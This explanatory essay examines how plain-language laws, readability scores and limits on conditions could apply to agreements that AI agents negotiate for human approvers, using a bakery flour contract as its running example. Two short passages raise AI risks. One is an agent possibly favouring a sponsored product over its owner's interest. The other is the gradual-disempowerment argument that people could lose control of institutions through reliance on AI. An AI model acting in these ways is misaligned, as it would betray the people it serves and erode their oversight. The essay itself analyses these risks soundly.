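# Complexity caps and plain-language mandates for agreements that humans must approve

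## Why limit the complexity of agreements that AI agents negotiate?

A complexity cap is a rule that limits how long, hard to read or heavily conditional an agreement may be. Legislators and regulators wrote such rules for insurance policies and consumer loans long before software could negotiate. The same rules could also apply to agreements that AI systems negotiate and people then approve.

An AI agent is an AI system that negotiates or acts on behalf of a person or organisation. Suppose a bakery needs flour for a year. The owner tells an agent how much to buy, roughly what to pay and which mills to avoid. The agent trades offers with the mills' agents, agrees on a text and gives it to the owner to accept or refuse. The owner is the approver, the person or group of people whose consent makes the agreement binding. For larger agreements, the approver may be a board of directors, a parliament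 or an electorate.

Approval matters because the agent works from incomplete instructions. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) notes that people cannot spell out everything they want, and that the agent may misread what they do spell out. Reading the finished agreement is the owner's last chance to catch either problem, and they are unlikely to catch it if they cannot understand the text. A good price is little evidence that the agent served its owner well. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives the example of a consumer whose agent saves hours of work and gets an agreeable price, but who still cannot tell whether a better offer existed or whether the agent had a reason to favour a sponsored product.

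### Cheap to write, slow to read

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market shape how people organise firms. Those costs include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Building on Coase, Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could do all of this work at very low marginal cost. Human negotiators are also impatient because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited by computing power, so it can open talks earlier, hold many at once and keep them going for longer. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026.

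Shahidi and colleagues do not predict longer contracts, though that is a fairly natural inference from their work. A contingent term sets an obligation that depends on what happens later. For example, a bakery might agree to pay more for its flour if wheat passes a certain price. Every such term has a front-end cost, which falls before signing, because somebody has to foresee the situation and draft a clause for it. When that cost is high, people leave the situation out and end up with an incomplete contract, one that does not set a separate obligation for every situation where doing so would be efficient.

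Suppose a mishap has a one in a hundred chance of occurring during the year and would cost the bakery $500. A clause covering it is worth at most $5 to the bakery, and no lawyer will draft it for that. An agent that can draft it for a few cents should do so, then move on to the next mishap. Two hundred such clauses are worth up to $1,000 together. But if the owner needs three minutes to understand each one, the set takes ten hours, and most owners will sign without taking that time. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in hiring, where AI makes tailored applications easy to send and can leave employers with a flood of them to screen. Finding out whether agents actually write more conditional deals requires testing them in negotiations.

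Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a political version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. In their account, politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Votes continue but matter less, and people may come to depend on more AI to review the system. This forecast is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements, and it concerns states more than individual contracts. But anyone who approves agreements could similarly keep signing them after they no longer understand them.

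### Not reading, and reading without understanding

An approver may never read the text, or may read it and fail to follow it. These problems call for different remedies.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small portion. The study tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sell software online. Its method, set out in an earlier draft (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), uses clickstream data, which records each page a person opens, in order, and the time spent there. Many people visit a software company's site for a manual or a help forum, so the researchers separated likely buyers from other visitors. They counted a shopper as having opened the licence if they spent at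 least one second on the page.

Self-reported reading rates are higher. The draft cites a survey of 92 contract-law students at Cornell, in which 4% of those who bought online claimed to generally read such contracts, at least twenty times the rate in the browsing data.

Bakos and colleagues tested an argument that lawyers and judges had long used against regulation, that a minority of careful buyers keeps the terms decent for everybody because sellers cannot afford to lose them. In one well-known worked example, a third of buyers are informed about price, which is more than a hundred times the two in a thousand who opened the terms in this study. The researchers also estimated the cost of one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, and found that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it.

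Those shoppers were buying software on terms that nobody could negotiate, which limits how far the finding applies to negotiated agreements. A bakery owner approving a contract for a year's flour has more at stake and more reason to read it, but may also trust the agent and skip the text. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) notes that most people see consent to boilerplate as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms. An AI agent's agreement fits neither category well, because the terms were negotiated but the person approving them took no part in the negotiation.

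The software shoppers could open a licence with one click, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms. Clearer wording might reduce that effort. But 998 shoppers in 1,000 never open the page, so rewriting it in plain language will help very few of them by itself, whatever comprehension experiments find about the people who do read. An easier text is what readers who get lost need, while non-readers need something short in front of them when they decide, or protection that does not depend on reading, such as a ban on certain terms. The problems of not reading and not understanding overlap, because people skip documents that they expect to be hard to read. In the 2009 draft, older and higher-income shoppers opened licences more often, and the researchers suggest that reading may be less of a burden for them.

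### Four kinds of complexity

The five instruments that come up most often are plain-language mandates, readability scores, key-facts documents, page limits and limits on the number of conditions. A plain-language mandate is a legal duty to write a document so that its intended readers can understand it. A readability score, such as Flesch Reading Ease, is a number based on sentence length and word length. A key-facts document is a short standardised summary that the approver must receive before consenting.

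| Kind of complexity | Example from a flour contract | Instruments that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard wording | "Purchaser shall indemnify and hold harmless the Vendor", for "the bakery covers the mill's losses" | Plain-language mandate; readability score |
| Length | Sixty pages of easy sentences | Page limit; key-facts document, which shortens the approver's reading but not the agreement |
| Logical complexity: the number of conditions, exceptions and cross-references a reader must combine to know what each side owes | "The price is fixed unless wheat passes $8, when clause 9 applies, except in March" | Limit on conditions |
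| Dependence on other documents | "Delivery follows the haulier's current terms" | None directly |

The sentence about March contains no hard words. A drafter could split it into four short sentences and improve its readability score, but the owner would still have to combine the same conditions. A plain-language mandate has the widest potential reach, since tangled logic prevents understanding as surely as legal jargon does, but its actual reach depends on how the legislature words the test. With a key-facts document, the full agreement still exists, so somebody has to write a precedence rule to determine which text governs when the summary and the agreement conflict.

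The haulier's terms are an example of incorporation by reference, which makes another document part of an agreement by naming it instead of reproducing it. AI agents create more opportunities to use this technique. In *Contracting By Agent*, an analysis from the American law firm FBT Gibbons, Patel (2026) lists the terms that may apply to one purchase by an AI agent: those of the merchant, the marketplace, the platform that runs the agent and the payment provider, plus delivery conditions incorporated by reference. The user may see only the agent's interface. If a page limit covered only the text on the screen, that purchase would count as a very simple agreement.

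### Approvers differ

Consumers approve many small agreements on their own and can rarely change the terms. The main danger for them is approving an agreement without reading it, and ten minutes is a long time to ask them to spend reading one.

Boards approve fewer and larger agreements. A board can pay lawyers to read the whole text and can send it back for changes. But its members often work from management's summary, so an unclear summary can do as much damage as an unclear contract. If an AI agent writes both the contract and the summary, the board has no independent account of the deal.

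A legislature can divide the reading among committees and staff, and its members can debate the text in public before they vote. Voters in a referendum have neither advantage, and they can only answer yes or no to a text they cannot amend. Each voter also knows that a single vote will almost never decide the result, so they have little incentive to study a long treaty.

A single cap is unlikely to suit every agreement. A limit on conditions that protects a bakery owner might make a merger agreement unworkable, even if the board's lawyers can follow all of its terms. A referendum may need a strict limit on what voters must read and a trusted body to read the rest.

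### What the law requires of an approver

Contract law does not generally require people to understand the terms they consent to. American buyers have a duty to read standard contracts, as Bakos and colleagues explain, and the law treats them as having agreed to reasonable terms whether they read them or not. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, covers programs that act without human review. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the state's version of the rule, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the resulting terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the act to AI shopping agents and concludes that they can "probably" bind their users. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), from the British law firm Cripps, notes that AI systems sometimes accept a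 provider's terms without seeking the user's explicit consent.

The American act does let a user undo a transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that no contract term can remove that right. Providers therefore have a good reason to add a review screen. A user who sees the screen and doesn't correct the mistake has arguably adopted the deal.

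Patel makes a related point about unconscionability, the doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms that one party had no real chance to consider. Companies usually defend their online terms by saying that the user had a chance to review them. That defence is weaker when only the agent went through the checkout, although Patel expects courts to remain reluctant to strike down standard terms wholesale. This gives companies a somewhat perverse incentive to show the bakery owner sixty pages of terms and an accept button, because doing so makes the deal harder to escape even if the owner understood none of it.

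Courts check whether websites present their terms clearly enough for users to agree to them. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the design of LendingTree's lending and insurance-comparison websites prevented "mutual assent" to their terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California found that the chatbot Grok gave no reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. Both cases involved human users and depended on how the terms were presented, which is a much lower bar than whether a user could understand them. The Ninth Circuit has also ruled on AI agents, but not on whether terms were properly presented. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) describes a decision that makes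 the person directing an agent responsible for its access to a password-protected website.

In Europe, the ordinary law of agency applies. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that an AI agent has no will of its own and generally binds the user only within the authority the user granted. More specific rules are still mostly proposals. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted companion terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

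The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which binds only where a state enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself release the person who used the system. Terms may also draw on a data source that changes continuously, so a text that a bakery owner approves on Monday can require a different payment by Friday. Under an optional article, the other side may not rely on an action by the system that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Duties to make the text intelligible come from other laws, chiefly consumer and insurance statutes that predate AI agents.

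## What do plain-language laws require, and what happens when they are broken?

American lawmakers have passed plain-language mandates since the 1970s, but for a long time nobody knew how many. A list from 1992 had 89. For *The Rise of Plain Language Laws*, Blasie (2022) searched the statutes, regulations and court rules of every state, the District of Columbia and the federal government, and found at least 776. The total is rough because a twenty-page regulation that mentions plain language once counts as one law, and so does a statute that governs many kinds of contract. Texas has 67 laws and Nebraska has three, but 44 of the Texas laws concern insurance documents, while one Nebraska law covers several types of insurance policy.

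Blasie sorts the laws by the standard they set for the drafter.

| Standard | What the drafter must do | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Produce a text that fits a general description | A care home's disclosure statement that a person of average intelligence and education can understand (Minnesota) | 696 |
| Readability | Reach a minimum readability score, or stay under a school grade level | Farm production contracts no harder than twelfth grade (Illinois) | 71 |
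| Hybrid | Combine a readability score with a list of writing features | Car and home insurance with a score of at least 40, short sentences and logically ordered sections (Arizona) | 48 |
| Features | Use or avoid particular ways of writing | Consumer contracts without confusing cross-references or exceptions to exceptions (New Jersey) | 41 |

Another 16 entries require an agency to write a standard. The counts add up to more than 776 because a law that covers two kinds of document is counted twice.

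Four-fifths of the entries are descriptive, so the typical American mandate specifies a result and lets drafters choose the method. A few of these laws also specify the intended reader. Minnesota's law on agricultural contracts uses a person with average experience in the industry. Washington State requires the summary of a home loan to be understandable to an average person without outside help, so a summary that borrowers could follow only by asking a chatbot would presumably fail.

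### New York's general duty

New York passed the first plain-language statute for consumer contracts in 1977. Wetter (1985), in *Plain Language in Pennsylvania*, traces it to Citibank's rewrite of its consumer loan note two years earlier, which prompted a state assemblyman to propose a bill. The statute is section 5-702 of the state's General Obligations Law. *New York Plain English Law*, a collection of statutes from several states, reproduces it as amended in 1994.

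The law covers home leases and agreements for personal, family or household purposes, up to $50,000. The firm must write the agreement "in a clear and coherent manner using words with common and everyday meanings" and divide it into sections with captions. The limit was already $50,000 when Wetter wrote in 1985, so inflation has narrowed the law's reach.

A firm that breaks the rule owes the consumer any actual loss plus a $50 penalty. In a class action, the penalties cannot exceed $10,000 in total. A lender that gave the same unreadable form to 100,000 borrowers would pay at most ten cents each in penalties, plus any losses the borrowers could prove. A firm that tried in good faith to comply owes no penalty. Consumers cannot sue once both sides have done everything the agreement requires. The firm may also use any wording that another law prescribes.

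Unclear drafting that violates a plain-language law does not make the agreement void. A consumer cannot raise the violation as a defence when the firm sues for payment, so a tenant who could not understand the lease still owes the rent.

### Connecticut's numbers

Connecticut's section 42-152 lets a firm choose between two sets of tests. One consists of nine fairly general requirements, including short sentences, everyday words and readable type, and substantial compliance is enough. The other is mostly numerical, and the contract must meet every test in full. Connecticut General Statutes' *Consumer contract to be written in plain language* (2018) sets these limits:

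| Feature | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average sentence | Fewer than 22 words |
| Longest sentence | 50 words |
| Average paragraph | Fewer than 75 words |
| Longest paragraph | 150 words |
| Average word | Fewer than 1.55 syllables |
| Typeface | At least 8 points |
| Space between paragraphs and sections | At least 3/16 inch |
| Blank border on each page | At least 1/2 inch |
| Section captions | Bold and at least 10 points if printed; underlined if typewritten |
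| Average line | No more than 65 characters |

The contract must also refer to the parties by name or with personal pronouns.

A firm can check all of this before it prints the form, which is an advantage over New York's "clear and coherent" standard. An AI agent could redraft a contract until it passed. But the tests don't limit the contract's total length or the number of conditions in it. The flour clause from the previous section ("The price is fixed unless wheat passes $8, when clause 9 applies, except in March") has 15 words, well within the sentence limit.

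Pennsylvania's 1993 act comes closer to limiting logical complexity. Its guidelines advise against sentences with more than one condition, exceptions to exceptions, and cross-references that do not describe what they refer to. A court must consider these guidelines when it decides whether a contract is easy to read and understand, but they are not strict requirements. A contract with forty conditions can also satisfy the guideline on conditions by putting each one in its own sentence.

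The financial consequences in both states are small. Connecticut allows $100 in statutory damages and, by Wetter's account, up to $100 in lawyers' fees. Pennsylvania allows actual losses, $100 in statutory damages and reasonable lawyers' fees. Neither state permits class actions, and the contract stays valid in both.

Pennsylvania's legislators had considered a much harsher 1983 bill that would have set statutory damages at $500 and made unreadable terms void against the consumer. Bankers, retailers, estate agents and insurers lobbied against it. Wetter counts more than eighty revisions and compromises before the bill died in a Senate committee. The version that passed the lower house had already dropped the rule on void terms.

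In both states, a firm is not liable if the consumer wrote the contract. Legislators presumably had in mind a tenant who drew up their own lease, but this defence could matter a good deal for AI agents. If a consumer's AI agent drafts a confusing clause and the seller's agent accepts it, the seller might argue that the consumer wrote it, even though the consumer first saw it on the approval screen.

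### Insurance policies need a score before they go on sale

Readability scores matter most in insurance. Blasie counts 212 plain-language insurance laws in 46 states and the District of Columbia. Many followed a model act proposed in 1978 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. The usual measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which runs from 0 (very difficult) to 100 (very easy).

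The required scores are low. Of the 107 insurance laws that Blasie lists as setting a numerical test, 66 require a score of 40. Only one, in South Carolina, requires 70. Wetter notes that a text scoring 40 is at a college reading level and about as difficult as the *Harvard Business Review*. Rudolf Flesch, who devised the formula, set the threshold for plain English at 60.

Florida's section 627.4145, also in *New York Plain English Law*, requires an insurance policy to have a readability score of at least 45. The insurer files the form with the state's insurance department, and an officer of the insurer signs a certificate that it reaches the minimum. The department can ask for more information to check the certificate, and it can accept a lower score where, for instance, the nature of the policy justifies one. If the form exceeds 10,000 words, the insurer may score two 200-word samples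 from each page instead of the whole text.

The insurer may leave a good deal out of the count:

- the company's name and address, the policy's title, the table of contents, captions, specification pages, schedules and tables;
- wording that a collective bargaining agreement requires;
- medical terminology;
- words that the policy defines;
- wording that the law requires, if the insurer identifies it and certifies that it qualifies.

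These exclusions have a sensible basis, since an insurer cannot shorten the name of a disease or rewrite a sentence that a statute dictates. But policyholders still have to read those words, which are often the hardest in the document. The counting rules also let insurers improve a score without making the text clearer. A semicolon counts as the end of a sentence, so a drafter can turn one 90-word sentence into three without making it easier to follow. The insurer also chooses whether to score a rider, an add-on that changes the policy, separately or together with the main text. If they are scored together, a difficult rider can have little effect on the average for a long, easy policy.

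A regulator can stop an unreadable policy before anybody buys it. California's insurance commissioner must refuse to approve a disability policy containing a provision that is "unintelligible, uncertain, ambiguous, or abstruse". This check doesn't depend on a customer reading the policy or suing over it, a considerable advantage because few shoppers open the terms. Florida's check is weaker because the state's insurance department relies on the insurer's own certificate unless it decides to look further.

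Insurers that sell nationally may follow the strictest state's law. Blasie points out that many of them use template policies from a national organisation, and writing one template that satisfies every state may be cheaper than keeping a different version for each. If so, a single demanding law could improve policies even in states that have no such law. Blasie suggests this as a possibility but has not tested it.

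### The European test of economic consequences

Article 5 of the European Union's Directive 93/13, adopted in 1993, requires sellers to draft the written terms they offer consumers in "plain, intelligible language". The directive sets no word limits. If the meaning of a term is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails.

Unclear drafting can have a more expensive consequence under Article 4(2) of the directive. Courts can review standard consumer terms for unfairness, but they generally cannot review the main subject matter of the contract or whether the price is adequate for what the consumer gets. This exemption applies only if the terms covering those matters are plain and intelligible. If they are not, a court may review them too, but it must still find a term unfair. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract continues if it can work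 without that term.

In *Kásler* (case C-26/13, 2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "plain, intelligible language" means. A Hungarian couple had taken out a mortgage in forints that the bank denominated in Swiss francs. The bank converted the loan into francs at its buying rate and calculated the repayments at its higher selling rate. Suppose the buying rate is 150 forints per franc and the selling rate is 155. A loan of 15 million forints becomes a debt of 100,000 francs, and repaying it costs 15.5 million forints before interest, even if the exchange rates never change.

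The borrower has to notice that two clauses in such a contract use different rates and work out the consequences, even though none of the words are especially difficult. The court held that a contract must be more than grammatically clear. It must set out how the conversion works and how it relates to the other terms, so that an average consumer, reasonably well informed and observant, can evaluate the economic effects.

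This test deals with logical complexity far more directly than Connecticut's does, but it is much harder to apply in advance, because a bank cannot be certain what a court will think an average consumer could work out. Failing it can also have much larger effects than breaking any of the American consumer statutes described above. The court allowed national judges to replace an unfair term with a default rule from national law if the contract could not continue without the term, since ending the contract could oblige the borrower to repay the whole loan at once. Later in 2014, Hungary's parliament replaced two-rate clauses in consumer loans with the central bank's official rate.

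AI negotiation could weaken this protection. The directive's fairness review covers only terms that the parties have not individually negotiated. A term that the seller drafted in advance and the consumer could not influence always counts as not negotiated. If a consumer's AI agent bargained over a term, the seller could argue that the review no longer covers it, but would have to prove that the negotiation took place. It is unclear how a court would treat a negotiation that the consumer never saw between two programs.

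### Did firms comply?

The best American evidence is more than forty years old. Six months after New York's law took effect, a market-research firm interviewed over 200 retailers, banks, finance companies and real estate firms. Wetter reports that 75% had revised their documents or were doing so. The figure was over 90% among banks and savings institutions and 36% among real estate firms. Seven in ten respondents said they would not have made the changes without the law.

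That is a large response to a $50 penalty, and it suggests that many firms comply with a rule because it exists, or because they worry about their reputation or the attorney general. But the revisions were often shallow. Firms shortened sentences, replaced some technical words and added captions, but largely ignored how they organised the information and whether they could cut any of it. Almost a third were unhappy with the result. A year after the law took effect, the director of New York's Consumer Protection Board complained that most tenants still could not understand their leases. The survey relied on firms' accounts of their own documents and did not test whether customers understood them.

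Lawsuits were rare. In the first few years of New Jersey's law, an official in the attorney general's office knew of two cases, one of them over a lease with a 197-word sentence, and one action by a district attorney. Supporters took the lack of litigation as a sign that the laws worked without burdening business. It could equally mean that consumers decided $50 was not worth a trip to court, or never learned that the law existed. Wetter cites commentators who thought insurance companies were "going through the motions".

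Wetter concludes that voluntary efforts such as Citibank's produce better documents than legal compulsion does. The comparison is not quite fair, because firms that volunteer probably already care about clear writing. More recent research does not settle the matter. Blasie left enforcement and penalties out of the survey, and notes that nobody has established whether a descriptive standard and a list of features lead to different documents.

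### New Zealand's Act, still awaiting repeal

New Zealand's *Plain Language Act 2022* carries no penalties. It requires government agencies to take reasonable steps to use language that is clear, concise, well organised and appropriate to the audience. The duty covers documents for the general public, such as guides to services and the forms people need to obtain them. Each agency must appoint a plain language officer and report every year on its compliance. Under section 14, the Act creates no right or obligation that a court can enforce. RNZ's *The end of jargon* notes that the bill closely followed the US Plain Writing Act of 2010.

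The centre-right coalition that took office in 2023 decided to repeal the Plain Language Act 2022. The Cabinet paper *Repealing the Plain Language Act 2022* (Public Service Commission, 2025) calls the Act's aim worthy but argues that legislation is the wrong tool and that annual reporting wastes resources. It acknowledges that agencies had kept costs down by giving the role the Act created to existing staff. It gives no figure for the savings from repeal and no measurement of whether public documents had become clearer.

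The repeal of New Zealand's Plain Language Act seems to have stalled. Parliament's page for the *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2026) lists the bill at second reading, with a committee stage, a third reading and royal assent still to come. On 23 September 2026, Parliament sat for the last time before the election, leaving more than 60 bills to lapse, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026). The repeal bill was probably one of them. The coalition then lost its majority and needed the Opportunity Party's support to form a government, according to the Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (27 November 2026). The Act therefore appears to remain in force, though the next government could revive the bill.

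### Firms and states are mostly outside these laws

Nearly all the contract laws described so far protect only consumers. New York's statute, Connecticut's and the European directive don't protect a bakery that buys flour for its business, for example. Many laws also exclude agreements above a certain value. In 1985, the ceilings ranged from $25,000 in Connecticut and Hawaii to $100,000 in Maine, and several states left out mortgages, deeds or securities. Wetter suggests that legislators thought these documents needed traditional language and that the people signing them usually had lawyers. As a result, the laws often don't cover agreements large enough to do serious damage.

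Blasie found only 13 laws on commercial contracts, in nine states and the District of Columbia, and no two jurisdictions cover the same kind of contract. Georgia's applies to tobacco growers and the companies they deal with. Texas has four on private prisons. Minnesota's law on agricultural contracts is probably the most useful precedent for agreements between firms. The state's agriculture commissioner reviews the text, considering several writing features and a readability score, but no minimum score decides the outcome. The intended reader is someone in the trade, so the contract can use terms that a farmer knows and a tenant in New York might not.

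When many people must approve a proposal, existing rules mostly regulate how it is described to them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires plain English in certain disclosures to investors, but this does not simplify the transactions being disclosed. Oklahoma requires the ballot title of a voter petition to explain the proposal's effect in basic words, without terms that have a special meaning in a particular trade. The measure itself can be as complex as its drafters like. The consumer statutes do not cover treaties, so a government could put the full text of a 2,000-page trade agreement negotiated by its AI agents to a vote without breaking them.

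## Can a readability score show that an agreement is understandable?

The Flesch Reading Ease score, the usual test in insurance laws that set a minimum, depends on two averages:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Longer sentences and longer words both lower the score. Adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word lowers it about as much as adding eight words to the average sentence. Nothing else affects the result, so shuffling the words within each sentence of a contract would leave its score unchanged.

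Rudolf Flesch published the formula in 1948, having fitted it to children's results on school reading tests. In 1975, researchers refitted it for the US Navy by testing 531 enlisted sailors at four technical schools on 18 passages from Navy training manuals. Their version, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, uses the same two averages but gives the result in years of schooling:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

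Neither the schoolchildren nor the sailors were working out what they owed under a contract. *Assessing plain and intelligible language in the Consumer Rights Act* (Conklin, Hyde and Parente, 2019) adds that formulas designed for school texts may not distinguish well between highly technical texts.

### One clause, two scores

This clause for the bakery's flour contract has 60 words and 90 syllables in a single sentence:

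> The buyer must pay the mill eight hundred dollars for each consignment, but if wheat exceeds nine dollars a bushel the payment increases by fifty dollars, but if the consignment arrives late there is no increase, but if bad weather caused the delay the increase applies again, but if the mill provided no written warning the increase is cancelled anyway.

A drafter can turn the four commas into full stops without changing a word:

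> The buyer must pay the mill eight hundred dollars for each consignment. But if wheat exceeds nine dollars a bushel, the payment increases by fifty dollars. But if the consignment arrives late, there is no increase. But if bad weather caused the delay, the increase applies again. But if the mill provided no written warning, the increase is cancelled anyway.

| | One sentence | Five sentences |
|---|---|---|
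| Words per sentence | 60 | 12 |
| Syllables per word | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 19 | 68 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 25.5 | 6.8 |
| Conditions | 4 | 4 |

The first version scores far below the 40 that many insurance laws require, and it breaks Connecticut's 50-word maximum for a sentence. The second scores well above 60, Flesch's threshold for plain English, and meets Connecticut's limits on sentence and word length.

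The full stops make the clause easier to take in, but the owner may still have to combine all five sentences to work out what to pay. For example, when wheat costs $10 and a snowstorm delays the flour by a day, the owner has to use all five to find that he owes $850 if the mill sent a written warning and $800 if it did not. The last sentence may even be harder to interpret than before, because on its own it seems to also cancel the increase for consignments that arrived on time.

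### Are consumer contracts hard to read?

In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) scored the terms of the 500 most popular American websites that use "sign-in-wrap" contracts, which users accept by signing up for an account, including Google, Facebook and Amazon. The median Flesch score was 34.2, about the level of an academic journal, and 498 of the 500 contracts scored below 60. The median grade level was 14.9, or almost three years of education after high school. In 70% of the contracts, the average sentence had more than 25 words. One games company limited its liability in a 161-word sentence.

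Benoliel and Becher want the law to require a Flesch score of at least 60 and a grade level of eight or lower for contracts aimed at the general public. Consumers would have no duty to read a contract that failed. A court could also replace an unreadable term with one that strongly disfavours the company, a much harsher penalty than the $50 or $100 in the consumer statutes of New York and Connecticut.

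The two scores agreed closely across the sample, with a correlation of −0.92. The correlation is negative because a high Flesch score means an easy text, while a high grade level means a hard one. This agreement is weak support for either score, since both formulas use the same two averages and would make the same mistakes.

In *The Readability of Contracts*, Arbel (2024) analysed about two million contracts from several decades and many industries. Arbel reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the median consumer agreement scored almost the same as a daily news article. The paper also criticises the scores, reporting that different tools can rate the same text up to 4.6 grade levels apart.

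The studies disagree partly because Benoliel and Becher compare contracts with a fixed recommended score, whereas Arbel compares them with other things people read. Everyday English can also fail the fixed standard. Schiess, in *Readable contracts (Part 2)*, scored more than a million words of everyday written English and got an average of 56, with a grade level of nine. If a law set the minimum at 60, a good deal of ordinary writing would fall below it.

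Benoliel and Becher justify the eighth-grade limit partly by citing claims that most American adults read at that level. Arbel calls the belief that Americans cannot read above that level an unsubstantiated myth. If Arbel is right, an agreement written at a grade level of 10 or 11 would exclude far fewer people than the recommended limit implies.

Even so, a median of 34 is well below everyday English, so the choice of benchmark cannot explain the whole disagreement. The choice of contracts and the scoring method probably matter as well. Benoliel and Becher used two formulas in Microsoft Word to score the terms of popular websites, which are a narrow slice of consumer contracts. Arbel combined all the existing measures into a composite, according to Hoffman in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*. Schiess scored a third collection of contracts,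 which averaged only 20, with 42 words per sentence. Scoring Benoliel and Becher's contracts and Arbel's with the same software would show how much of the gap between them remains.

Arbel's comparison relies on the kind of score that the paper criticises. If these scores are unreliable, a contract with the same score as a newspaper may still be much harder to understand. The comparison is stronger as an objection to the proposed law, which would penalise companies for writing at a level that newspaper readers apparently manage.

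A newspaper reader can skip a paragraph and still get the gist, but someone who misses one exception in a contract may lose money. Consumer contracts are also long, as Hoffman notes. Document length doesn't affect either Flesch score, so a sixty-page agreement can score as well as a one-page agreement in the same style.

### Do people understand texts with better scores?

Conklin and colleagues ran the general exclusions from each of seven British travel insurance policies through five readability formulas on six calculators. For one policy, the results ranged from 12 to 21 years of education. Even a single formula, the Gunning FOG index, gave results more than four and a half years apart, because calculators split words into syllables differently and may count "fine-tuning" as either one word or two.

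The researchers then gave consumers 28 short stories about holiday losses and asked whether the policy would pay. In one, a resort in Kenya closes because of civil unrest just before the traveller is due to fly. Consumers did not give significantly more correct answers for policies with better scores, and they generally did not understand what the exclusions meant for them.

Seven policies are too few to rule out a modest relationship. All seven were also hard to read, with pooled scores from about 14 to 19 years of education, so a much easier policy might have done better. Conklin and colleagues still see some use for scores, mainly for judging whether wording is plain. They are more sceptical about using them to judge whether a reader can grasp the consequences, and point out that Dr Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham* has a grade level of −1.3. It would be hard to explain the economic effects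 of an insurance policy in words of one syllable.

An older series of five Navy experiments used much easier texts. Researchers rewrote eight passages from a reading test with simpler words and shorter sentences, which cut the average grade level from 11.3 to 5.5. With one exception, the changes made no practical difference to recruits' comprehension, whether they were strong or weak readers. The experiments tested almost exactly what a drafter does when editing to reach a target score, although the texts were not contracts.

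Scores also seem to predict reading effort poorly. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) measured how easily adults read English texts from recordings of their eye movements. Traditional formulas, commercial products used in education and the leading language models of the time all predicted reading ease worse than the simple word properties that psychologists use to predict reading times. Asking a model to rate a contract's readability was therefore not an obvious improvement on Flesch. The result held for native and non-native speakers, but it does not directly show whether people understood what they read.

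### Counting rules, conditions and cross-references

Katz and Bommarito (2013) tried to measure logical complexity directly in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*. They ranked the titles of the United States Code, the main collection of federal statutes, by the effort a person would need to learn what is in them. Their framework combines structure, such as how deeply provisions nest inside one another; language, including how varied the vocabulary is; and interdependence, measured through the citations that link one part of the law to another. A short title with many citations to other parts of the law could therefore rank as more complex than its length suggests. They present the framework as a first step, and the ranking does not show whether readers make more mistakes with the titles it rates most complex.

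Colliard and Georg (2023), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, did test readers. They treat a regulation as a computer program and sort its words into operands, the things a rule is about ("bank", "maturity", "one year"), and operators, which tell the reader what to do with them. Operators include logical words such as "if" and "excluding", mathematical expressions such as "above", and words that impose a rule, such as "shall". From these they calculate several measures:

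- length, the total number of words;
- cyclomatic complexity, a measure borrowed from software engineering that reflects how many paths a program can follow, and which they estimate by counting logical words;
- the quantity of rules, which they estimate by counting words that impose one;
- the number of different operands, roughly the number of concepts a reader must keep track of.

The flour clause has five paths. The buyer pays the basic price if wheat is cheap, and the higher price if wheat is expensive and the flour arrives on time. If the flour is late, there are three more outcomes, depending on the weather and the warning. Both versions of the clause have the same paths and the same number of "ifs", so splitting the sentence would not reduce its cyclomatic complexity.

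To find out which measures predict mistakes, Colliard and Georg generated 38 artificial regulations modelled on Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital. Each regulation assigned risk weights to different kinds of asset. The researchers gave 118 finance students a bank's balance sheet and asked them to calculate its risk-weighted assets under nine of these regulations, with bonus marks for correct answers. The students got 69% of the answers right overall, but this ranged from 38% to 100% for individual regulations.

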